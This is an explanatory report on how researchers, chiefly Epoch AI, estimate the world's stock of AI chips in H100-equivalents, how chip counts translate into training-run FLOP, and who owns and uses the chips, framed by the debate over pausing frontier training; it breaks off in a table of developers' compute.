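# Measuring the installed AI compute stock and the largest training run it could support

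## What is an H100-equivalent, and how do chips add up to a training run?

The AI compute stock is the world's supply of chips for training and running AI models. No public register lists these chips, so researchers estimate the total from chip makers' sales, customs records, company disclosures and satellite images of data centers. They usually state it as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The total limits the size of the largest model anyone could train. It also comes up in the debate over whether to pause training of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones.

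### What the chips do

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists mostly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. To run the network on a piece of text, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies those by the parameters and adds up the products, layer after layer. Most of the multiplications don't depend on one another, so a processor that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary one. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for this job. The main families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and Blackwell is a later one. An H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research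 institute, produces much of the public data on the installed stock of AI compute.

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. By the usual convention, multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two FLOP. FLOP measures an amount of work, such as a whole training run. It is sometimes confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed.

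A training run is the continuous process that sets a model's parameters. The computer feeds the network an example, compares the network's prediction with the right answer, and then works backward through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives the arithmetic. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all:

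training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens of text would take about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula includes only the active parameters.

Training runs take up a small part of a developer's chips. The same chips also run experiments (smaller trial runs, tests of new methods, the production of artificial training data) and inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers or actions. The clearest breakdown is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI worked out from press reports of figures shown to investors that the company spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of the $5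 billion to the final runs that produced released models. So roughly 7% of OpenAI's spending on computing went to the runs people usually mean by "training".

The same authors found shares of 22.6% and 12.3% at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their spending when they went public. Three companies are a small sample, and the shares measure money rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher. Inference has also taken a growing part of the computing. By 2025, OpenAI's was split about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A developer that wants a bigger run must buy or rent more chips, or take them from its researchers or customers.

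### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, but they take less circuitry to multiply and less time to move, so halving their length roughly doubles a chip's speed. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well if engineers are careful. Developers typically trained in 32-bit before 2019, and then 16-bit became standard. Epoch AI believes 8-bit is now widely used at the major labs for training as well as inference. Some formats already use only 4 bits, so there is little room to shrink numbers further.

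A chip's value in H100-equivalents (H100e) is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which does about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's GB200 at 2.53 H100e and lists Amazon's Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion operations per second, which works out to about 0.66 H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit figure instead. All these peaks are "dense" figures, which exclude the higher speeds that some data sheets advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero.

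Chip counts can be very misleading without this conversion. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them, 65% more than in the previous quarter. The computing power of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100e because newer, faster models made up more of the total (Somala and You, 2026, *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*).

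Choosing 8-bit over another format usually makes little difference to the ratios between chips. Most chips speed up by about the same factor when the numbers get shorter, so a chip with twice the H100's 8-bit peak generally has about twice its 16-bit peak too. A more serious weakness is that H100e is a data-sheet figure that leaves out how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory and exchange them with its neighbors. For inference, these speeds often matter more than arithmetic. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. H100e is therefore a doubtful guide to how many users the stock could serve. It is a much better guide to the size of a training run, which is a count of operations, though even in training the chips fall well short of their peak.

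### From chips to a training run

Few developers still publish the parameters and tokens behind their best models, so the six-operations formula often has nothing to work on. The other way to size a run starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak operations that does useful work in the run. It never comes close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes 40%. An older Epoch AI guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, lists measured values from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Denain and Wu assume only 15–35% for the Chinese developers, whose H800 chips match the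 H100's peak 16-bit speed but have slower memory and connections. They assume even less for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewarded for good results, because most of that work is inference.

Take 100,000 H100s that work for 100 days at 35% utilization. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. In 16-bit arithmetic:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

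In 8-bit arithmetic the peak is twice as high, so the same chips would do about 6 × 10^26 operations over the same 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Larger runs may well have happened since, but the leading developers have disclosed little about their training after early 2025. At about $2 per chip-hour, the going rate in 2024, renting the chips for the run in the example would cost around $480 million.

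An H100's peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit operations as for 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI's database counts both equally. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit on the same chips for the same length of time will do twice as many operations, provided that utilization holds up, and the database will record a run twice as large. Utilization will drop if memory was already the bottleneck, because the chips will spend more time waiting for data. The 8-bit peak is also open to some dispute. For the one 8-bit model in their sample, Denain and Wu used a peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second, about a quarter below the figure in the H100e definition.

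The other inputs are often less certain than the format. Epoch AI has better evidence on the chips used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than on the model's total FLOP, but its estimates still range from 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and from 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the low ends gives 3.6 million chip-days and multiplying the high ends gives 16.5 million, a more than fourfold spread even before accounting for uncertainty about utilization. The worked example, at 10 million chip-days, falls inside that range.

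### Five counts of chips

The first term in the formula, the number of chips, causes the most trouble, because several different counts go by the name of "compute".

| Count | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | All chips delivered to customers, switched on or not | World, end of 2025: about 20 million H100e |
| Chips running | The sold chips that are installed, powered and working | World, end of 2025: about 12–16 million H100e |
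| Chips owned | The chips one company bought, including any it rents out | Google, end of 2025: about 5 million H100e |
| Chips used by one developer | All the chips a developer works on, whether its own or rented | OpenAI, end of 2025: about 1.7 million H100e |
| Chips in one run | The chips that train the same model at the same time | GPT-4.5, 2024: 40,000–100,000 H100s |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives the two world totals and the figure for Google. More chips have been sold than are running, because installation takes time. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get delivered hardware into service, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. Chip makers may also book a sale when the chip reaches the firm that assembles the server, which adds to the delay. Nobody outside the industry knows the average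 lag between sale and operation. The 16 million figure is based on a lag of one quarter, and the 12 million figure on a lag of two.

The company that owns a chip is not always the one that uses it. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip owners attributes them to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's heaviest users of AI chips, hardly appear in a table of owners. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, gets only part of Google's 5 million H100e, because Google rents many of them to other firms and uses others for search and advertising. Contracts can also quickly change who uses the chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, though it had built the data center for its own models.

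The largest reduction is from one company's chips to a single training run. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e (Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million) are spread over many data centers and cover all of its research, training and inference. A single run can use only a fraction of them, and its chips need fast connections to one another. The 100,000 H100s in the worked example are only 0.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, yet in 8-bit arithmetic they would be enough to exceed the largest known run. Putting all 20 million into the formula instead would give a run 200 times as large. Whether a run near that size is possible depends on who controls the chips, where they are and how well they can work together.

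### Why the stock matters to the pause debate

In this debate, a pause is a halt or cap on frontier training runs, and it may also stop chip production, research and inference. Compute overhang is existing computing capacity that frontier training has not yet used and that developers could use as soon as a limit is lifted. The post-pause jump is the size of the first large run after a pause divided by the size of the largest run before it. For example, if the largest run before the pause used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the first large run after it used 5 × 10^27, the jump would be tenfold.

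## How many AI chips have been sold, and how many are running?

The most complete public count of the world's AI chips is Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database, released in January 2026. Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, but they do publish revenue, and executives, journalists and analysts reveal a lot about prices. For most makers, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing revenue by price. Where revenue data can't support an estimate, it uses evidence from data centers or other analysts' counts.

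### Nvidia

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the computing power in the database, according to Epoch AI, so errors in counting them matter most. Nvidia reports its revenue from data-center computing every quarter, separately from networking equipment. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the next three quarters. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of it came from hardware and the rest from software and cloud services.

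Epoch AI next splits the hardware revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't give a regular breakdown, but its executives talk about the mix when they present results. For example, they said Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of computing revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2025. Epoch AI then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price of $25,000–32,000 for a Hopper chip sold in 2024, $33,000–42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000–49,000 for the newer GB300.

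Those prices are the least certain part of the calculation. Large customers get discounts, and some buy complete servers from Nvidia, which raises the company's revenue per chip. Analysts put the price of a rack of 72 GB200s at $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, and part of that money counts as networking revenue.

Nvidia has also released figures that can be used to check the result. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper figures are close, but the Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low. Rounding can't explain all of that gap, because Huang gave the number as 6 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside the package, two to a chip). Even the top of Epoch AI's 90% range, added up over every quarter,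 only just reaches 3 million. Taken at face value, Huang's numbers would add about 0.9 million H100e to Nvidia's total, or roughly 8%. The true gap may be smaller, because Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper, weaker Blackwell models than Epoch AI assumed, which would mean more chips but less computing power in each.

Huang's statement also shows how much the estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price. He put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion in revenue to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, well above Huang's 4 million, while at $30,000 it would be 4.2 million. Epoch AI therefore set its Hopper prices somewhat higher than most press reports suggest.

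### The other chip makers

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and orders production from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year and about $20 billion in 2025, including networking chips and custom processors for other customers. Broadcom's managers have said that custom processors account for roughly 65–70% of this revenue, or $8–8.5 billion in 2024. Meta reported spending nearly $1 billion with Broadcom that year, so Google probably spent $7–7.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent around $12 billion in 2025.

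TPUs have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates the price from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, plus Broadcom's profit. It thinks Broadcom's gross margin is around 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. This gives about $4,100 for the v6e, the main TPU of 2025, and $12,000 for the v7. Outside estimates for the v7 run from $8,000 to $13,000. Epoch AI also has to guess how many of each version Broadcom made each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with people who know the industry.

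Because many of the inputs are uncertain, the model uses Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the middle 90% is the uncertainty range.

Epoch AI has had the most trouble estimating the number of Amazon's Trainium chips. In January 2026, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman) estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The estimate started from two data centers that Amazon had built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and company statements suggested that the two sites held about 1.3 million chips, which Epoch AI guessed was about half of all Trainium2 chips. On February 5, Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million in total. Epoch AI's revised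 estimate for the two sites is about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, which would be nearly three quarters of Amazon's total.

Morgan Stanley's forecast had come much closer. In early 2025, the bank predicted from Amazon's share of TSMC's packaging capacity that TSMC would make 1.1–1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. But You and colleagues, who knew of the forecast, thought it had turned out too low. Epoch AI's corrected estimate for 2025 is 1.1 million. It now relies mainly on Amazon's figure for chips "landed", which could mean delivered or running. As of February 2026, the estimate left out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence.

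AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data-center products, which combines AI chips and ordinary server processors. It did say that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the first three quarters of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that AI chips made up between 25% and 53% of data-center revenue, depending on the quarter. It then divides that AI chip revenue by prices ranging from about $10,000 for an older MI300X to $30,000 for an MI355X to estimate how many chips were sold.

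For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on other analysts' counts, which vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the more powerful 910C. Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave a total of only 200,000, though it may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settled on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, which it converts to 530,000 H100e with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's numbers would come to about 390,000 H100e, below that range. In its data notes, Epoch AI cautions against taking the ranges for Huawei's unit counts too literally.

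The database has since added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, which sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025, equivalent to about 29,000 H100s in computing power. Chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several startups are still missing. Epoch AI thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### The totals

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates as of late January 2026. The data for Nvidia and Google start in 2022, and the rest start in 2024.

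| Chip maker | Main evidence | Sold through September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Reported revenue and estimated prices | 10.7 million H100e |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and estimated production costs | 2.8 million H100e |
| Amazon | Chips at two data centers, later a company figure | 1.5 million H100e (about 0.9 million after the correction) |
| AMD | Partly disclosed revenue and estimated prices | 1.0 million H100e |
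| Huawei | Other analysts' counts | 0.6 million H100e |
| Total | | 16.5 million H100e (about 16 million after the correction) |

The first estimate for Trainium2 was 1.8 times too high, but even an error that large changes the world total by only about 4%. An 8% error for Nvidia would change it more. According to Epoch AI, most of its 90% ranges for individual chips and quarters span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. The ranges for Nvidia are usually narrower. Errors for different makers should partly cancel in the total, but an error in the price of Nvidia's main chips would affect the estimates for many quarters at once.

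Press reports and later Epoch AI publications give different totals, mostly because they refer to different dates. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of over 15 million H100e when the database came out on January 8, 2026. Nvidia's latest results at the time ended in October, so most of the last quarter of 2025 was missing. With the full quarter, the total for the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. More than half of that compute was less than a year old.

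### Checks on the totals

The strongest outside check on the chip counts in Epoch AI's database is whether manufacturers could have supplied enough parts and packaging. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two. Nearly all high-end AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS. Both the memory and the packaging were scarce in 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much of each the chips in its database would have needed and compared this with how much the industry could supply. It estimated packaging supply from industry reports of TSMC's capacity, and memory supply from suppliers' statements, including one from Micron that put the whole 2025 market for high-bandwidth memory at $35 billion.

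Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD needed about 87% of the packaging supply and 90% of the memory supply. A large undercount is unlikely, because making 20% more chips than estimated would have required more packaging and memory than existed. A large overcount would also be surprising, because it would mean that much of the packaging capacity went unused in a year when TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said it was sold out. The four designers' estimated needs were especially close to the packaging supply around the start of 2025, at 98% in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the next.

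The comparison is approximate because analysts' figures for TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, and Epoch AI had to estimate how many chips fit on a wafer and how many are faulty. The comparison tests whether the sales estimates are consistent with the supply chain, but it isn't a second count of the chips.

The factory figures also include chips that Nvidia had made but not sold. Epoch AI estimates that US export rules left Nvidia with 600,000–700,000 H20s, a weak model for the Chinese market, in April 2025. Reuters reported that it held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. Counting the H200s as sold would have added 0.7 million H100e to the stock, since each counts the same as an H100.

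Power use is a weaker test. The Decoder reported that the January 2026 release put the chips' power draw at over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's power figures are the chips' rated maximum, and a data center typically draws about twice as much as its chips, so the total would be 20 gigawatts or more if everything were running. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100e, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, 16 million H100e would need about 18 gigawatts. A July 2026 guide listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI computing at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York state. These estimates are consistent, but much of the evidence comes from the same chip specifications. It would rule out an error of, say, a factor of five in the total, but not one of 30%.

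Another approach is to count the chips site by site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) tried this with public reports of large installations, but its dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. That estimate comes from comparing the dataset's total with chip production and sales figures, so site counts still depend on the sales totals and can't yet confirm them.

### How fast the stock is growing

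Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI computing power. One is 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7× to 4.1×. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives the other, 2.5× a year since 2024. The rates differ mainly because they cover different years. Both are calculated from the computing power sold each quarter, although the Epoch AI page with the 3.3× figure describes it as growth in total available computing capacity.

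Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The 3.3× trend includes that year and the 2.5× trend leaves it out. Nvidia's sales, which have the longest record in the data, follow much the same pattern. Measured in H100e, they grew 4.6× between the third quarters of 2022 and 2023, then 2.4× and 2.9× in the following two years. The 2.5× rate is the better starting point for projecting sales beyond 2026, because sales are unlikely to grow as fast as they did in 2023 from today's base.

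The total stock can grow faster than sales for a while. In 2025 it roughly tripled, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024, because the roughly 13 million H100e sold that year joined a stock of only about 7 million. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

Growth may already be slowing further. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no Rubin revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

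Shipments of Google's TPUs have grown much faster than the market. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended around the start of August, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs. That equals about two thirds of the TPU computing power in the January database, which covered three years of sales. The average chip shipped provided about 2.5 H100e. Broadcom also began production shipments of a new model, the TPU 8i, during the quarter, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

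We can use these growth rates to extrapolate the total from the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* dates the latest update of the sales database to November 24, 2026. Chip makers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at a rate of 2.5× a year, they sold about 19 million more by the end of September 2026, for a total of around 39 million. The exact rate makes little difference, since 2× would give 37 million and 3× would give 41 million. Li found that 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year, and applying that growth to the 16 million of September 2025 gives a similar total of about 42 million. The sold stock was probably around 40 million H100e in the autumn of 2026. This is an extrapolation, so any error in the 2025 total carries through to it.

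### From sold to running

Epoch AI's range of 12–16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 comes directly from cumulative sales. The high figure is all the compute sold by September, one quarter earlier, and the low figure is all the compute sold by June.

Because so many of the chips are new, a three-month delay between sale and operation means that 20% of the stock is not yet running, and a six-month delay means that 40% is not. In a market that grew 10% a year, the shares would be only about 2% and 5%. On the extrapolation above, about 31 million H100e were running at the end of September 2026 if the delay was three months, and about 25 million if it was six.

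The evidence on the lag is thin. CoreWeave's disclosed installation times may not be typical. Its whole business is renting out chips quickly, so other owners may well be slower. Amazon's Indiana site suggests how far plans can slip. Amazon planned to have a million Trainium2 chips there by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated that the site had about 714,000 in late December, with a range of 500,000 to 1 million.

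Some chips will also stay in storage longer because the building meant for them is unfinished or has no power yet. Neither of Epoch AI's lags accounts for this separately, and there is no public count of such chips. They can't be counted from sales figures, because company accounts don't distinguish chips in a warehouse from chips in a running server. Rental prices don't show how many there are either. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year. Higher prices give owners a strong reason to switch their chips on, but a shortage caused by many chips being stuck without power would also raise prices.

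Other chips have broken down. A February 2025 estimate put the share lost to failures at 7%, and at most 27%. If the same shares applied at the end of 2025, a 7% loss would reduce the 16 million H100e to about 15 million. With the two-quarter lag and the highest failure rate, only about 9 million would have been running. That combination is possible but unlikely, so 12–16 million remains a reasonable working range.

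Retirements have little effect on the total stock so far. Epoch AI doesn't subtract old chips from its totals. It estimates that a typical Nvidia chip lasts three to six years, though the exact lifetime is disputed. The chips in the database that were sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e. If their owners had scrapped all of them by the end of 2025, the stock would have shrunk by only 8%. Retirements would matter more if sales stopped growing, because old chips would then make up a larger share of the stock each year.

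### Why peak speed misleads for inference

The amount of inference that the stock can do has grown much faster than its total in H100e, and the reason is memory.

A model writes text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation from memory. The fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so a chip with faster arithmetic but the same memory will mostly spend more time waiting. Serving many users at once helps, because the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it for all of them. But the conversation records also take up memory, and they get very long when a model works as an agent. In most of training, the chip processes many tokens together, so it does far more arithmetic per fetch.

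H100e does not reflect these differences. An H200 counts as one H100 although it has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The B200 and B300 both count as 2.53 H100e in the sales data, although the B300 has 288 gigabytes, up from the B200's 192. Customers value the extra memory. Epoch AI estimates that they pay 10–20% more for the B300 in its usual form, which on paper is no faster at 8-bit calculations.

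In November 2026 Li published the Inference Performance Index, which is designed to capture this. It compares chips by their memory and their connections to other chips as well as their arithmetic. Li applied the index to the chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold growth in capacity to run agents. That capacity grew faster than 8-bit computing power because newer chips made up more of the stock, so each H100e could handle nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. Better memory also speeds up reinforcement learning, since most of that work is inference.

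Demand for inference may be growing faster still. Epoch AI has warned that a "compute crunch" is probably near if current trends continue, especially for the long conversations that agents need. In a crunch, a developer would lose more revenue for each chip it moved from serving customers to a training run.

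## Who owns the chips, and who uses them?

Most of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 belong to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and each probably had access to more than a million H100e. Companies disclose little about ownership or use, so researchers have to estimate both.

### How to work out who bought the chips

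As far as outsiders know, Google and Amazon sold few or none of their own chips to other companies through 2025, so Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. The owners of Nvidia's chips are harder to identify because Nvidia has many customers and rarely says how much each one buys.

Nvidia regularly reports what share of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers. In the first half of 2025, it put "large cloud service providers" at about 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, since Meta had no cloud business. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia put its top five customers, this time including Meta, at slightly over 50%. Adding Meta to the earlier figure would have brought it to around 60%, so the group's share had fallen.

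In an estimate running through January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent, Alphabet. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and converted the result into shares of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which made up about 88% of the company's total. It estimated Microsoft's share at 21%, Meta's at 11%, and Amazon's and Google's at 8% each.

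These shares are for 2024, and Nvidia sold almost three times as much computing power in 2025. We can check whether Meta's 11% share still held by looking at its capital expenditure (capex), which is its spending on buildings and equipment. Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so an 11% share would be $22 billion, or roughly 30% of Meta's $72 billion capex. But Meta had already spent about 30% of its capex on Nvidia in 2024, and in Epoch AI's more detailed calculation, an 11% share would mean that this percentage fell in 2025. That is hard to believe, because Meta's capex was growing mainly because of AI. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue to about 13%, which is $26 billion, or 36% of Meta's capex.

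The check can't determine the number to within a percentage point or two. When Epoch AI estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex, it got about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft, both slightly below its final shares. Capex is an even weaker guide to purchases by Amazon, which also builds warehouses, and Google, which fills many of its data centers with TPUs.

Analysts have given Oracle less attention. It spent about $35 billion on capex in the year to November 2025, half as much as Meta, but Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of the money on computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025.

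Hyperscalers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly larger than their share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that they pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If they make up half the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of

(1 − 0.5*d*) / (1 − *d*)

That works out to 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount.

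CoreWeave's holdings are easier to estimate because the company discloses so much. It is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that it had about 781,000 H100e running at the end of 2025 and owned 852,000. CoreWeave's revenue provides a better check on this estimate than is available for any of the hyperscalers. At typical rental prices, the running chips would have earned about $4.9 billion over the year, close to the $5.1 billion in revenue that CoreWeave reported.

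### The largest owners

| Owner | Chips owned, end of 2025 | Main types |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million H100e | 3.7 million H100e of TPUs, 1.2 million of Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | about 3 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 1.8 million Nvidia, 0.5 million AMD |
| Amazon | about 2 million | Nvidia and Trainium in similar amounts |
| Oracle | about 1 million | Nvidia, some AMD |
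| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Nvidia |

The figures for Google and Meta are medians from Epoch AI's models. Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are rougher, and come from applying the revenue shares to the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold and then adding AMD and Trainium chips. The five hyperscalers in the table account for about two thirds of the world total, a little less than the 71% that Epoch AI calculates from its full dataset. Their share was 63% in early 2024.

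Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which puts Google's TPUs at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Chinese companies hold just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. The remaining owners include dozens of neoclouds and national projects outside the US, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

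Nobody has a full list of these smaller owners. Epoch AI estimates their holdings by subtracting the known owners' holdings from the total, so a mistake about a large owner can change the estimate for the smaller ones. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips, which had inflated both the "Other" category and the world total by about 1 million H100e.

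Since then, new financing deals have made it harder to say who owns a chip. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than 1 gigawatt of TPUs. Investors committed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, which buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. AI XPV Platform legally owns the chips, but Anthropic is the one that can train models on them. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs itself, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

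### From OpenAI's electricity to its chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total computing capacity over time, and it did so in units of power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to H100e in three steps.

The first step is to decide whether the gigawatts measure the power of the computing equipment alone or of the whole data center, including the cooling. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on the equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the whole data center, the equipment's power would be lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

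The second step is to work out how much power each chip needs. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 about 2,090. But a GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so it provides much more computing power per watt. If OpenAI had used only H100s, its 1.9 gigawatts would have powered 1.3 million H100e, compared with 2.3 million if it had used only GB200s.

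The last step is to estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. Assuming a longer delay gives fewer Blackwell chips and a lower total. The estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, about 17 times the estimate for the end of 2023.

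OpenAI's spending gives a second estimate of its compute. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. Epoch AI used these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divided by the price of a chip-hour. The result for the end of 2025 is 1.64 million H100e, very close to the power estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, but their ranges overlap.

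Neither estimate is likely to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the total by as much as about 25%. OpenAI doesn't control these chips and can't move them to a training run, so the total without them is the better guide to what it could train.

### The five largest developers

Epoch AI published the following estimates in September 2026. They cover all the chips available to each developer for research, training and inference.

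| Developer | Median, December 2025 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
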